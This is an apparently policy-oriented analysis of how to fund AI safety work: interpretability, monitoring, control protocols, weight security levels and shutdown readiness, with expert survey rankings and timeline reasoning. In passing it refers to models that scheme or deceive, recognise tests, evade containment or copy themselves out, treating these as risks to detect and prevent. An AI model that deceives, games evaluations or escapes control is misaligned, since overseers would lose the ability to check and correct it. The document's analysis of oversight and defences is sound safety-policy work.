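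Very strong security could also slow detection research. Under the Task Force's draft, interpretability researchers who need direct access to the weights would have to work inside a sealed part of the network, where code runs only after testing and approval. Each sealed part would have to fit in one building, which might make it impossible to train a model across several data centres. According to the draft, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned model, but it doesn't yet include any specifically for a misaligned model.

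Experts disagree about whether Level 5 is worth having. Some of the experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed thought Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operations. They disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

Most companies also have a long way to go. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3. Nevo and colleagues generally advise completing one level before paying for the next. But a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures immediately.

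### When interpretability might be reliable

In April 2025, Amodei estimated that a dependable scan of a model was five to ten years away, which would be between 2030 and 2035. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* gives the same range and describes it as a projection by AI companies, but its source is Amodei, so it isn't an independent estimate.

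Gülen (2025) reported in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* that Anthropic had set itself an earlier target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, which is about a year away. The company could meet this target while understanding only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, since a tool can recognise a fault without explaining everything around it. But it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had succeeded, because nobody can count the problems a tool has missed.

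### The seven investments compared

| Investment | Money or compute | Delay to research | Time to build | Use with the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | No good figure | Probably little | Until 2030–2035 for a dependable scan | Methods may carry over, but findings about one model may not |
| Evaluations | No good figure | No good figure | No good figure | Less informative if models recognise more tests |
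| Monitoring | About 20% of the inference monitored | No good figure | About four weeks for OpenAI to expand an existing system | Good while models reason readably and monitors keep up |
| Control protocols | No good figure | No good figure | No good figure | Needs new tests for each model |
| Deployment restrictions | No good figure | "Great" at OpenAI, with no number | A day for a simple block, weeks or more for strong isolation | Needs new tests, and probably tighter limits |
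| Weight security at Level 5 | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale data centres | Possibly severe, but no good figure | Two to five years; technology for running finished models exists now | Buildings and staff vetting carry over |
| Shutdown readiness | No good figure | Mostly when someone orders a halt | About four months from the Hugging Face attack to Control Room | Good on the developer's own servers |

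Others might take longer than OpenAI did, because it already had monitors and a large engineering staff, and a public failure had given it a reason to act quickly.

The last column is the least certain. A secure building will still be there for the next model, but that model may be better at getting around its defences. Thiergart doesn't think any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and values containment for the extra time it provides. Interpretability could fail if developers switch to a kind of model that existing tools can't interpret.

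### What specialists would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), done for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most direct evidence on how experts rank this work. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 technical topics, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits.

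Participants rated topics in their own areas of expertise from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 topics that had enough ratings by multiplying each topic's average scores on the two statements.

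| Topic | Type | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for deception, scheming and related traits | Detection | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | Detection | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Finding hidden abilities | Detection | 4.38 | 4.25 | 6 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | Detection | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | Intervention | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
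| Weight security and key management | Intervention | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Access control and interface hardening | Intervention | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | Intervention | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Analysing a model's features and circuits | Detection | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |

Detection takes the top places mainly because it scored well on tractability. Access control scored as high on importance as testing for deception but fell to 44th because few participants thought $10 million would achieve much there. The ranking is therefore a good guide for someone with $10 million, but not for a government with $10 billion. O'Brien and colleagues recommend cheap work on evaluations and oversight within two years, and larger programmes on infrastructure security over two to five years.

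The samples are also tiny. Only four people rated control mechanisms on each statement, and if one of them had scored the topic's importance one point higher, it would have risen from 15th to joint ninth. Different people rated different topics, and some may have favoured their own field. The survey closed more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. It also left out governance, so it can't show how experts would rank the authority to order a shutdown.

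Two later exercises come closest to updating the 2025 survey. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a 2026 paper, written with RAND and others, that drew on more than 20 experts. They judged shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices the most cost-effective priorities. Many of the most important priorities were also among the hardest to carry out. Incident response does better here than in the 2025 survey, where a topic combining it with security monitoring came 33rd. However, the 2026 paper covers only security. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey that closed on 15 July 2026, just before the attack became public. Its participants work in national security, so their answers don't update the technical ranking.

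### How the time left changes the order

The best use of money depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Suppose two projects cost the same. New limits on agents' permissions would avert 10% of the expected harm and take a month. A research programme would avert 30% but take five years, and would be useless if dangerous systems came first. The programme is the better choice only if a funder thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of having five years. At a 20% chance, it would avert 6% of the harm on average, and at 50% it would avert 15%.

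If only a year is left, developers should extend existing monitors to all their agents, remove permissions that agents don't need, write rules for when to pause, and rehearse a halt, because they can finish these steps in time. The steps include both detection and intervention, so short timelines don't favour either as a whole. Short timelines do weaken the case for interpretability research that needs a decade and for Level 5 buildings that don't exist yet.

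Slow work becomes much more attractive if we have ten years. Restrictions designed for today's models would have to keep working through several new generations of models, while an understanding of how models form their aims might remain useful throughout. Ten years would also leave time to redesign chips, which the Task Force says takes years and requires developers to involve chip makers early.

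The forecasts in these sources leave little time for the slow projects. FAS cites experts who expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027, several years before Amodei's range for interpretability. The Task Force notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if the Task Force meets its goal, Level 5 may not be available until the models for which it matters most already exist.

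People who are unsure how much time is left can pay for the early stages of a slow project and decide later whether to finish it. Nevo suggests small pilot data centres that run models but don't pretrain them. These would test the technology and, in an emergency, could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

### When AI does the work

AI may soon shorten some of these lead times much more than others. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defending against other models. But AI can't speed up pouring concrete or vetting employees as much as it speeds up programming.

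For example, an interpretability project might need five years of research, and a secure data centre one year of research and three of construction. If AI made research five times as fast, the interpretability project would take one year instead of five, and the data centre 3.2 years instead of four. This difference is a reason to start on buildings, chips and legal powers now, and to set aside computing power for research that AI could do later.

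Researchers would still need to be able to trust the results of automated safety research. They can test a new security barrier by trying to break it, but an AI's explanation of what another model intends is harder to check. Automation may therefore help with intervention sooner than with detecting a model's intentions.

Attackers will have AI too. Nevo expects them to adopt new tools faster than defenders, who often need evaluations and approvals first.

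### What companies would pay for anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to fund some of this work themselves. Customers don't want agents that delete their files, and a developer whose agents attack another business may have to pay for the damage. Monitoring and isolation protect against both. Companies also want to stop rivals from stealing their weights. They have more revenue to draw on. Casper and Mindermann report that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year, but The Next Web notes that OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

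Nevo gives two reasons why companies will still spend too little on security. Much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on other people, and a company that spends on security, like one that pauses, falls behind competitors that don't. Governments could change those incentives. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a given security level.

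Some detection work has a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can have a reason to understate their models' abilities if high scores would bring them under stricter rules. Independent tests for hidden abilities are therefore a good use of outside funding, provided the testers get access to the models.

A funder should count only the benefits that would not have happened without the grant. If better monitoring would avert 10 units of harm, but there is an 80% chance that the company will pay for it anyway, a grant averts 2 extra units on average. If a shared set of incident procedures would avert only 5 units, but there is a 20% chance that companies will produce it themselves, a grant averts 4 extra units on average.

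By this test, a donor with a few million dollars can probably add the most through independent evaluations, shared tools and incident procedures. Level 5 data centres need money from governments or the companies themselves, since $10 million is only 0.1% of $10 billion, although a donor could pay for design work. FAS also wants the US government to support research on AI reliability and security. If a grant pays for monitoring that a company would have installed anyway, it mostly frees up the company's own money, which the company may then spend on making its next model more capable.
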